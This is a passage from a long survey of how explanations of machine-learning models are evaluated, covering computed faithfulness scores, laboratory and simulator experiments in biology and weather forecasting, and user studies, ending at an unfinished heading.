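Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score that never changes an input. They start from three principles:

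- **Local contextualization.** When the case being explained changes, the score should not always prefer the same explanation.
- **Model relativism.** The same holds when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Comparing every explanation with one fixed answer key breaks the first two principles, and deletion-type scores break the third. The alternative, called AXE, treats an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

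1. Record the model's prediction for every case in a data set.
2. Take one case, and keep only the *n* features that its explanation ranks highest.
3. Find the *k* cases that are most similar to it on those features alone.
4. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
5. Repeat for every case. The score is the share of predictions that match what the model actually did.

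Each case has its own explanation, so each case gets its own set of neighbours. Researchers who don't want to choose *n* can repeat the procedure for every possible value and combine the results.

In the paper's example, the data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, ignoring X₂. The explanation is for the point (2, 2), where the output is 1. If it ranks X₁ first, the neighbours are points with X₁ close to 2. These all come from the two right-hand clusters, where the model outputs 1, so the score is close to 1. If it ranks X₂ first, the neighbours are points with X₂ close to 2. Half of these are on the left, where the model outputs 0, so the score is about 0.5.

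Rawal and colleagues compare this with PGI, which slightly disturbs the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. Disturbing X₂ has no effect, as it should, but disturbing X₁ changes the output only if it moves the point from 2 to below 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that happens about three times in 100,000, so PGI can't distinguish the explanations. Larger disturbances separate them but also produce more points outside all four clusters.

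The main experiment uses models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. Each model decides by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but ignores that attribute on the artificial inputs these methods would use to examine it, so they attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote correct and deceptive explanations for ten such models, trained on lending and criminal-justice records, and checked whether each score rated the correct ones higher. AXE did so for all ten models and PGI for seven. PGI's counterpart PGU, which disturbs the unimportant features and checks that the prediction changes little, did so for three.

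PGI's seven successes overstate how well it works. In two of them, explanations that named an unrelated feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones. AXE has a perfect record, but the deception works through unrealistic inputs, which AXE never uses. Its absolute values are also hard to interpret. Deceptive explanations still scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so a score of 0.75 for a single method would mean little without something to compare it with.

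A more basic limitation is that AXE gives high scores to explanations that rank predictive features first, whether or not the model uses those features. If X₂ in the worked case were a near copy of X₁, an explanation that ranked X₂ first would score almost 1, although the model ignores X₂. This would happen constantly on a temperature map, because neighbouring boxes are near copies of each other. Rawal and colleagues developed the score for tables, which have far fewer features than a map, and did not test it on images.

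In a test of four explanations of one diabetes prediction, scored using five neighbours, SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. With so few neighbours, each gap of 0.2 is presumably due to one patient.

### Credit for cancelling noise

Deletion scores also favour explanations that highlight a suppressor, a feature that helps the model only by removing noise from another feature. In Example A of Haufe and colleagues, setting the suppressor X₂ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that gives X₂ a large score looks faithful. Retraining doesn't help, because a new model without X₂ also gets only 87%. The removal scores correctly reflect the model's reliance on X₂, but they are misleading if read as evidence that X₂ itself is related to the outcome.

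AXE gives the opposite result on this example. The best model cancels the noise so well that its output is independent of X₂, so neighbours chosen by X₂ alone predict that output no better than chance. Neighbours chosen by X₁ alone predict it about 87% of the time. With *n* = 1, AXE would give a lower score to an explanation that ranked X₂ first, even though X₂ has the larger weight. A scientist looking for clues about the outcome might prefer that result, but it would mislead a developer deciding which features to drop.

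Huang and colleagues recommend SHAP for tables because of its higher faithfulness, and Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation for images. Haufe and colleagues list all three among the methods that give credit to uninformative features. Both can be right, because a faithfulness score doesn't penalise such credit. Haufe and colleagues add that Shapley values, like the faithfulness test, are built on removing features, so the method and the test have the same weakness.

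The recommendation also rests on limited evidence. Huang and colleagues list four comparisons on tabular data that favoured SHAP, but two of these tested it against only one other method. Another comparison favoured LIME over SHAP. Huang and colleagues call these evaluations indicative rather than definitive, and recommend a thorough evaluation for each new use.

### Choosing the flattering score

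Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular faithfulness scores. The method one score ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest, and some scores depend strongly on settings their inventors did not document.

With so many scores available, authors can often find one that favours their method. If six methods were equally good and eight scores ranked them independently, any given method would have a 77% chance of coming first on at least one score. Real scores overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but authors can also vary the replacement value and the size of the disturbance. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, observes that papers on new methods for counterfactual explanations generally show them beating earlier methods on selected scores. Some methods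 are even trained on the scores themselves. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, trains its explanations directly on deletion and insertion. This is a sensible way to get good deletion scores, but those scores are then no longer independent evidence.

Rawal and colleagues argue that the problem is general. Many scores measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on artificial points around the input. For any such score, one can define an explanation method as whatever does best on it. One common choice of artificial points gives LIME, another gives SHAP, and as the points close in on the input, the method becomes the gradient. Choosing such a score therefore in effect determines in advance which method will do best.

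*Navigating Disagreement* is more hopeful, arguing that scores disagree mostly because they test different things, rather than because they measure badly. A heatmap could mean that the forecast depends on the bright boxes, that the bright boxes would be enough to produce it, or that the brightness predicts how much the output will change. Each score tests one of these readings, so the choice of score has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

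The paper gives the example of American lenders, who must state their principal reasons when they turn down a credit applicant. Official guidance says these reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, so they can't be judged by how sensible they sound. The guidance also suggests comparing the applicant with the average of those who just passed or the average of all applicants, but requires neither. So even a legal rule only narrows the choice of score and doesn't settle it.

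Sarpong and Commey advise using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. Stefanowski describes a rule for handling these disagreements that he and colleagues developed for counterfactual explanations. It discards an explanation if another is better on at least one score and no worse on the rest. In Bommer's study, this rule could keep both the z rule and a slope-based method, since each does better than the other on at least one score.

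Agreement between scores wouldn't prove an explanation correct either. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, and warns that an explanation can have high fidelity and still be wrong.

### Why compute them at all

Dembinsky and colleagues defend computed scores as objective and quantitative, and as cheaper and quicker than experiments with people. The scores depend too much on the replacement value to be called objective, but they can fairly be called repeatable if researchers report their settings. Two groups who run the same deletion test on the same network and heatmaps will get nearly the same number, while two oceanographers may disagree about the same heatmap.

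The better argument for scores is that other people can check them for faults. Picard and colleagues could change the replacement value because the procedure states one. Wang and Wang could submit random numbers in place of a heatmap and see that they scored better. Haufe and colleagues could work out mathematically what happens to a suppressor. An expert's remark that a heatmap "looks physically reasonable" may be well founded, but it has no setting to vary or formula to check, so its faults are much harder to find.

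Such checks also take little computing time. For the Seattle network, deleting up to half the grid boxes in steps of 1%, for every test month, would take 8,400 runs, which a laptop could do in seconds. Researchers could then repeat the test with other replacement values, and with random patches of ocean in place of the bright regions.

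## Testing explanations by experiment on the system studied

Blanking out grid boxes in the Seattle network's input changes its forecast without changing the Pacific, but biologists can often change the real system they study. If an explanation identifies a certain gene as one a model relies on to predict which tumours resist a drug, a laboratory can switch the gene off and see whether the tumour cells become less resistant. Nobody has to know the right explanation beforehand, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone found the proposed one.

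### Criteria for models of cells

Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, review models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. They propose four criteria for what they call a mechanistically faithful explanation:

1. When experimenters change the proposed cause, the effect goes in the predicted direction.
2. The explanation changes when the state of the cell or its surroundings change in a relevant way.
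3. Small changes to irrelevant features don't overturn the explanation.
4. Researchers can challenge the explanation with a different kind of measurement.

This is not faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The first criterion is about the cell, so an explanation could satisfy it even if the model had reached its prediction some other way. The third resembles a robustness score, but a researcher must first decide which features are irrelevant.

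The fourth criterion guards against a model that looks right only because its test resembles its training. A model that learned from gene activity may predict gene activity well, errors included, so a more informative test is whether the cells also look different under a microscope or survive longer. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) applies this idea to images of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It compares attention maps, which show where in the tissue a model gives most weight, with gene activity in the same tissue. The maps captured real patterns of gene activity, but a map's tidiness was a poor guide to whether it matched the biology.

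### Three steps for crops

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of deep learning in crop research*, worry that plant scientists will run long, fruitless experiments on highlighted stretches of DNA. They propose three steps. The first is an attribution benchmark, in which researchers simulate a trait, for instance by letting ten chosen genes control yield, and count how many of those genes appear among the model's top ten. The second is to check, using real data, whether the highlighted genes fit existing knowledge. The third, which they find most convincing, is to knock out a highlighted gene, block it with a chemical or use natural variants, and see whether "the model's prediction or the actual plant phenotype" changes as expected.

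They also want every study to answer four questions. Do the top features lie within about 50,000 DNA letters of a region already linked to the trait? Are they active in the relevant tissue? Do they share a biological pathway more often than random genes do? How does the explanation compare with one from a simple method, such as linear regression? The first two questions test plausibility, and the last two are harder to pass by luck because they include a comparison.

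Existing knowledge can be a poor guide even when it seems solid. Biologists often expect a DNA letter to matter if evolution has preserved it across species. Li, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Retracing and rewriting the evolutionary trajectories of mammalian developmental enhancers*, measured the effects of mutations throughout five mouse enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of nearby genes. Overall, the size of a mutation's effect did not correlate with how well evolution had preserved the letter, and functional sites were better preserved than other positions in only two of the five enhancers. Some preserved letters may matter in other kinds of cell, but a researcher who graded heatmaps of these enhancers by whether they highlighted preserved letters could easily have marked down a correct heatmap.

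### Editing two identical stretches of DNA

Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, tested explanations by editing the DNA of living cells. Much of a cell's DNA is tightly packed and hard for other molecules to reach. Certain proteins open it up by binding to short sequences called motifs. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the DNA sequence alone how accessible each stretch is in mouse embryonic stem cells. They then used a version of SHAP to find the motifs that influenced the network's predictions, and computed how much accessibility it predicted would be lost without each motif.

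The network predicted that a motif's effect depends heavily on its neighbours. One enhancer contains two identical copies of a motif for the protein Sox2, one close to three other motifs and one further away, and the network rated the close copy as more important. To test this, the researchers disabled each copy in turn with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA at a chosen place. Disabling the close copy reduced accessibility more than threefold, while disabling the distant one reduced it only slightly. Each copy served as a control for the other, since a method that used only the motif's own letters would have rated them the same.

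At a second enhancer, the researchers changed two letters in a motif so imperfect that a conventional search could easily miss it, and accessibility fell significantly. Disabling this motif and a neighbouring one together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as the network had predicted. The network predicted the direction of all these effects correctly, although the sizes differed slightly.

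Two enhancers are too few to estimate a success rate, but Weilert and colleagues also checked the accessibility network's motifs more broadly, using a separate experiment that had recorded where the proteins bind. The network had not been trained on those data. The main motifs it identified consistently showed binding by the right protein. For one motif, even the 5,000 best matches among sites found only by a standard pattern search showed almost no specific binding. Binding doesn't prove that a protein opens the DNA, so the edits were still needed.

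Li, Aziz and colleagues describe a case closer to medicine, in which a model called ProteinTalks was trained on measurements of how drugs and other interventions change a cell's proteins over time. SHAP scores suggested that the protein AKR1C3 was a cause of drug resistance. Researchers then reduced its production with small RNA molecules, and the results supported the proposed role. Li, Aziz and colleagues call this an exception that depended on unusually rich data, and they don't regard the SHAP scores themselves as evidence of a mechanism. Testing one protein also can't show how often SHAP scores identify proteins that have the proposed role.

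Predictions of a gain in activity may be a more demanding test than predictions of a loss. Li, Lalanne and colleagues used a network's predictions to choose mutations for five enhancers. One to seven mutations were enough to switch an enhancer off, but attempts to strengthen one reached a limit that differed between enhancers. There are probably many more ways to break an enhancer than to improve it, so mutations that switch one off as predicted need to be compared with random mutations.

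### When a simple list does better

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) documents a failed explanation of Geneformer, a neural network trained on the gene activity of 30 million cells. Geneformer's attention weights show how much it draws on one gene when processing another, and some researchers read them as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov checked this map against an existing experiment that had turned down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 cells.

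For each of 280 of these genes, the test was whether the attention weights ranked the genes that responded above those that did not. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene ranks above a randomly chosen non-responding one, so guessing gives 0.50.

| How the genes were ranked | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.70 |
| Correlation with the activity of the gene turned down | 0.70 |
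| How much each gene's activity varies between cells | 0.88 |

The last ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters turn down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably scores highest because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Adding the attention weights to simple statistics like this one didn't improve the predictions. If Kendiukhov had compared the attention weights only with guessing, their 0.70 would have looked like a success, just as the cancer signatures did before Venet and colleagues compared them with random genes.

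The paper also tested the model itself by switching off some of the 324 components that compute attention in Geneformer. Some of these components match known gene regulation much better than others. Switching off the 50 best matches made no significant difference to the score, while switching off 20 random ones lowered it very slightly. So the components that best matched known gene regulation were not the ones that mattered most for this task.

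In a second cell type, attention did beat correlation (0.75 to 0.66), but the simple ranking beat both (0.87). Kendiukhov notes that a gene may respond indirectly, through other genes, so the test is not a direct check on a map of direct regulation. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports better results for models of proteins but concludes from the mixed record that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world.

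### What a result decides

Suppose an explanation highlights a gene, and switching that gene off makes tumour cells less resistant, as predicted. This supports the claim that the gene affects resistance, but it doesn't show that the model used the gene. The model may have relied on a correlated gene, and the explanation method may have split the attribution between the two, as observational Shapley values did with waist size and body mass index.

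A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The activity of some genes may depend on how long a sample sat before freezing, and a good model could use such a gene as a suppressor variable, to correct for the effect of that delay on other genes. An explanation that highlighted the gene would be correct about the model, even though switching the gene off in living cells would not affect the disease.

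The experiment may also have changed more than the explanation was about. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* removed single binding sites for the protein CEBPB from the DNA sequences given to the model AlphaGenome, then compared the model's predictions with experiments on cells that lacked the protein altogether. Some predictions matched the experiments in direction, and the paper attributes the disagreements partly to the loss of the protein throughout the cell, which can mask what one site does. That is reasonable, but researchers can find a similar reason for almost any failed prediction.

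To avoid this, Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, ask researchers to state beforehand which observation would most challenge their interpretation.

It helps to run two experiments, one on the model and one on the cells.

| Changing the gene in the model's input | Changing the gene in living cells | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alters the prediction | Alters the outcome | The model relies on the gene, and the gene matters |
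| Alters the prediction | Has no effect | The model relies on a suppressor, a marker that isn't a cause, or a coincidence |
| Has no effect | Alters the outcome | The gene matters, but the explanation was wrong about the model |
| Has no effect | Has no effect | Nothing supports the explanation |

These are only the most likely readings, because when one gene is missing, another can compensate for it, in the model or in the cell, and hide a real effect. Even so, the table shows that Wu and colleagues' third step should say "and" instead of "or", because a changed prediction and a changed plant are evidence for different claims.

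DNA models are well suited to this pair of experiments because their input is the sequence itself, so researchers can make the same edit in the computer and in the cell, as Weilert and colleagues did. If a model takes protein levels as input, the two experiments are unlikely to match, because lowering one protein in a living cell will usually change others too.

The right experiment also depends on the claim. Modhukur and colleagues separate four questions about a highlighted molecule: whether it influences the model, whether it is associated with the disease in new samples, whether changing it changes the disease, and whether measuring or targeting it helps patients. A molecule can be useful for diagnosis without causing the disease, so a knockout that left the disease unchanged would not count against that use. Similarly, a drug can target tumour cells by binding to a protein on their surface,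 even if the tumour could survive without that protein. Their example is DLL3 in glioblastoma, where experiments confirmed that the protein is on the cell surface and that a small designed molecule binds to it. This use does not require evidence that the tumour depends on DLL3, but delivery in living animals still needs testing.

### When nobody can change the system

Climate scientists can't warm the tropical Pacific to see how Seattle's temperature changes three months later, but they can run the experiment in a simulator built from the equations of physics. They warm the simulated ocean, change nothing else, and compare Seattle's temperature with that in an unaltered run. This tests a claim about the real ocean only as far as the simulator is accurate, but the simulator's behaviour doesn't come from the network being tested.

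*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) runs a test of this type. It uses an AI weather model to find the small disturbances that would most alter the forecast track of a tropical cyclone, then puts them into a physics-based model. These disturbances grew rapidly in both models, and more than the others compared. The two kinds of model are not fully independent, because AI weather models usually learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

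Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) describe an example from *GeoXplain*, a tool for displaying heatmaps of the AI weather model Aurora. Two attribution methods highlighted similar areas for a humidity forecast over Zurich. At longer lead times, the highlighted areas moved to western France and northern Spain, which is where the wind was blowing from. Koprolin and colleagues consider the pattern plausible but warn that visual agreement isn't enough to establish a physical mechanism. Changing the air over northern Spain in a physics-based model would test whether it affects humidity in Zurich.

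Researchers can also check whether an AI weather model as a whole responds to disturbances as physics requires. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four models perfect values for a single variable, such as temperature or wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. In the atmosphere these variables depend on one another, so correcting one should improve the rest. Two of the models carried the correction over to other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. According to the paper, others need more development before anyone relies on them for this purpose.

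*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models for the butterfly effect, in which the smallest disturbances grow fastest. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI models they grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. Larger disturbances behaved similarly in both kinds of model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found that four recent AI models missed the rapid early growth, though errors correctly spread to larger scales.

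The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Solving the equations of physics backwards fails almost at once, because processes that normally smooth out differences amplify them in reverse. The network was therefore doing something other than solving those equations backwards.

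Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The AI model Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 1-hour version responded to tiny disturbances much more like a physics-based model than the 24-hour version did, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. They suggest that the more accurate models learn how small processes affect large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth that small processes cause.

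That may be a worthwhile trade-off for forecasting, but it is a problem for anyone who uses a gradient map to learn about the atmosphere, because these models depart most from physics in how they respond to very small changes. As with the Lorenz-63 network, a map that describes the model correctly can still be wrong about the weather.

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside GraphCast, another AI weather model, and labelled them by the weather in which they were active. When they returned a feature labelled "convection" to its calm-weather level, the predicted deepening of seven tropical cyclones weakened by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, compared with less than 0.1 for other features that were active about as often, so the model clearly uses this feature. But when they removed another feature, which follows the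 model's own grid and matches no recognisable weather, the error of a two-day global forecast rose by 19%. An expert looking for physical meaning would probably have ignored that feature.

Strengthening the convection feature reduced the error in storm intensity by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they used the other storms to choose the strength, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4. A simple statistical correction reduced it to 2.3. They caution that the labels are only associations, so these experiments don't show that the feature represents convection.

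When researchers can't intervene on a system, they can also test an explanation on periods withheld from training. For example, they could forecast Seattle's temperature in those periods from the El Niño region alone, and compare the result with forecasts from other regions of the same size. This would test an association, not a cause. The Seattle study's 14 test years also contain only a few El Niño events, and success in ordinary years may not carry over to extremes outside the record. AI weather models have failed to forecast such extremes. Astronomers can't intervene on a star either, but they can test an explanation on objects observed in a later survey, or in simulations that vary one property at a time.

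### Which explanations get tested

Experiments take enough time and money that researchers test only a few explanations. In plants, one common technique uses chemicals that cause hundreds or thousands of unwanted mutations, and *In silico prediction of variant effects* notes that removing these takes time-consuming rounds of breeding. Leek, Taub and Rasgon (2012), in *A statistical approach to selecting and confirming validation targets in -omics experiments*, describe how geneticists usually choose which results to confirm. Some confirm only their most significant results. Others pick a few for their biological interest, so judgements of plausibility affect which results are tested.

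*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* gives some idea of how strong this preference is. In papers on genome-wide experiments, the genes named in the title or abstract come disproportionately from the 20% that scientists have already studied most. The data concern genome-wide experiments in general, but the same habit would leave the most surprising explanations untested. It would also inflate the success rate, because a gene that the literature already links to a disease is likely to pass the test whether or not a model highlighted it.

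The choice of denominator matters too. *Large-scale discovery of neural enhancers for cis-regulation therapies* tested which enhancers control which genes in human neurons. Each of two earlier studies had predicted about 43% of the confirmed enhancer-gene pairs, but only 2–3% of all the pairs those studies had predicted were confirmed. These were predictions, not feature attributions, but a paper that reports a few confirmed explanations also leaves open what share of all its explanations would be confirmed.

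Small follow-up studies can also succeed by chance. Modhukur and colleagues discuss a paper that used an explanation method to single out the gene NR5A1 in ovarian cancer and called it a "candidate biomarker and druggable target". The laboratory evidence came from testing 18 genes in ten tumours, without correcting for the number of tests. With 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 60%. Modhukur and colleagues class the evidence as inconclusive.

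Publishing only successes makes larger problems easy to miss. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) complain that most work on genomic models uses one explanation method and reports isolated successes. In their comparison, methods often contradicted one another about the same prediction or missed known binding motifs. They want standards like those of clinical trials, which must report harmful outcomes as well as good ones. In drug discovery, *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* finds that researchers still rarely design experiments in advance to test explanations of how drugs act through biological networks.

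Models may also do worse on ordinary cases than on the striking ones that laboratories prefer. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* measured genetic variants whose effects were mostly small, and two recent deep-learning models had limited ability to predict those effects.

Leek and colleagues recommend confirming a small random sample of the results instead of the most attractive ones. For explanations, the sample should also include features the model did not highlight. A laboratory that can afford 20 knockouts could randomly draw ten highlighted genes and ten others. If eight of the first ten and two of the second ten had the predicted effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. Testing the 20 most plausible genes would cost the same but give the laboratory nothing to compare the successes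 with.

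## Whether evaluation with people is worth doing

Some researchers would keep people out of tests of explanations, largely because some explanations can be tested without asking anyone's opinion. If an explanation singles out a gene, for example, a laboratory can switch that gene off and observe the effect. Other researchers complain that the field hardly ever involves people. They disagree partly because "human-centred evaluation" can mean subjective ratings, task-based studies, or having experts look for faults in an explanation. Someone who thinks ratings are nearly worthless as evidence may still want more task-based studies and more criticism from experts.

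### The argument that people are indispensable

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* that explainable AI is supposed to meet society's needs, so a method's value depends on how well it does that, and finding out requires studies with people. They also think the existing studies hold the field back. They analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation for comparison. The participants and settings also had little in common with real users and applications. They want better studies and less reliance on functional evaluation.

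Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender can't know that it worked without checking that somebody received and understood it. They also point out that no drug company would sell a medicine based only on theory, simulations and trials in mice. They respond to the objection that samples of people are biased by saying that the standard data sets of machine learning are biased too, and researchers still use them.

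The best evidence that evaluation with people is worth doing is that it has produced unwelcome results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes studies in which popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated those methods. A deletion score could not have revealed this, because it doesn't involve the task. Such studies take a lot of time, according to the same article.

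Many studies also use the wrong comparison, giving one group an explanation and the other none. If the explanation is a heatmap, a difference between the groups may come from what the heatmap shows or just from having one to look at. Shymanski and colleagues consider this design flawed and want researchers to use a better baseline than no explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also finds that many user studies lack rigour, and proposes standard guidelines for reporting them.

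Suh and colleagues make an exception for science. They see little need for a broad user study when researchers use explanations to discover how something works, because the discovered principles "can be checked directly by the relevant domain experts". Experts can do this when a network rediscovers El Niño, but it is much less clear that they can for the weak Indian Ocean signal in the European winter forecasts, where they disagree about the answer.

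### Fewer than 1%, or more than a fifth

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract suggesting that people took part in testing. After reading these, they discarded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest reported an evaluation with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. Nauta and colleagues had found studies with people in 22% of papers, about 30 times that share.

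A third figure lies between them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

| Review | Papers covered | How it identified studies with people | Share with such a study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
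| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Reviewers read the papers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability at three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | A language model answered set questions about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, over a decade | Phrase search of titles and abstracts, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |

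Much of the gap comes from the phrase search, which matched a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't match "user study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned a user study with 200 participants would count as having none unless the abstract also used one of the listed phrases. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 papers, nearly five times the 128 that this search led to.

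The search can't be the whole reason, because even 607 papers would be only 3.3% of 18,254. The reviews also covered different kinds of paper. The 18,254 papers only had to mention explainable AI in their abstracts, so many of them presumably just apply an existing method to new data. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a new method, whose authors have more reason to test it.

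So 0.7% is a lower bound, and the true share is probably much higher. For papers at the main computer science conferences, a tenth to a fifth is more realistic. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. By any of these estimates, most researchers who develop explanation methods do not test them with people.

The quality of the studies is arguably a bigger problem than their number, since doubling the number of similar studies would add little. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the paper's explanation and an obviously flawed one.

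### The argument that people should not judge correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can't judge faithfulness, they say, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. People can judge plausibility, but confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

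They also object to judging explanations against answers that people have marked in advance. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but annotations describe what the model should have used. Comparing explanations with these annotations rewards the ones that make the model look sensible.

They also rule out task performance as a test of faithfulness. A program could explain a text classifier by highlighting random words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking explanations, reject the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the classifier reached its answer.

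Forward simulation has the same loophole. If a film review is obviously positive and the highlights fall on commas, a participant can work out that the classifier must have called it negative. The participant has predicted the output correctly without learning which words the classifier used.

Participants' good performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but performance can reveal something about correctness if researchers hold everything else constant. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' accuracy fell when only the correctness of the heatmaps changed. This suggests that Jacovi and Goldberg go too far in calling performance and faithfulness unrelated. Researchers can rarely isolate correctness in this way when they compare real methods, because the heatmaps differ in many ways at once.

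Some scientists, including Huang and colleagues, have reached similar views. In computational biology, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (2026) that answers assigned by people favour what researchers expect to find. Methods good at discovering new biology may then score worse than methods that confirm what is already known. For instance, one common test of programs that combine different measurements of cells gives the best score to the program that makes the measurements overlap most. The test assumes that the measurements all contain the same information, but a biologist might want to find out whether they do.

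Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and call such an explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, to judge when a method is faithful enough for a given use. Evaluation with people can help with that judgement because how much error is tolerable depends partly on the user. The threshold of correctness that Baer and colleagues suspect is an estimate of how much error users can tolerate, and no computed score could have produced it.

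### Testing the method and its presentation separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose using mainly computation to test the algorithm that extracts information from the model, and people to test how the interface presents that information.

The separation makes sense because the same information can be easy or hard to use. "XVIII" and "18" are the same number, but "18" is easier to multiply. Sokol and Vogt also describe research in which people who saw a diagram of a decision tree, a human-readable model, wrongly took the feature at the top to be the most important. The information was correct, but the display misled them. A study that tests only the finished explanation can't show whether the information or the display failed.

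They model evaluation on software testing, in which programmers check each component alone, then in combination, then as a complete program, and finally with its users. LIME, for example, has one component that divides the input into features, another that generates similar inputs, and a third that fits a simple model, and each can go wrong separately. They consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one a waste of effort.

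Sokol and Vogt hope that this would spare researchers many unnecessary user studies. Someone who invents a new way to compute counterfactual explanations would only have to test the computation, since people have already tried out explanations of that type. But Sokol and Vogt also say that results from user studies often don't carry over from one setting to another. A display that suits loan applicants may confuse oncologists, so researchers may still need more user studies than Sokol and Vogt hope.

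They would also exempt models that are interpretable by design from tests of correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this exemption. Researchers once regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Testing components separately can also miss errors that arise between them, as when the doctor mistook age for a risk factor. The explanation method correctly identified the model's use of age and the bar chart displayed it clearly, so both components would pass their tests. Only a test of the whole system, in which a doctor answers a question about the disease, would catch the mistake.

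Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a similar division with three levels: mathematical guarantees, computed scores and experiments with people. The experiments should measure whether an explanation improves performance on a specific task, not whether people find it plausible, satisfying or faithful. Their most useful idea is to test, for each task, whether a good score means a useful explanation, which researchers usually assume. Suppose that forecasters using various heatmaps try to spot which Seattle forecasts will fail. If the methods with better deletion scores consistently helped them more, researchers could afterwards use the deletion score instead of repeating the experiment. Colin and colleagues found no such link for huskies and leaves, so researchers should not assume that one exists for other tasks.

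They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, which is what scientists usually want.

| Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
| --- | --- |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks | 13 |
| Used quantitative scores | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
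| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |

Still, about three quarters of respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier work found that people were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

### Plausibility as a means

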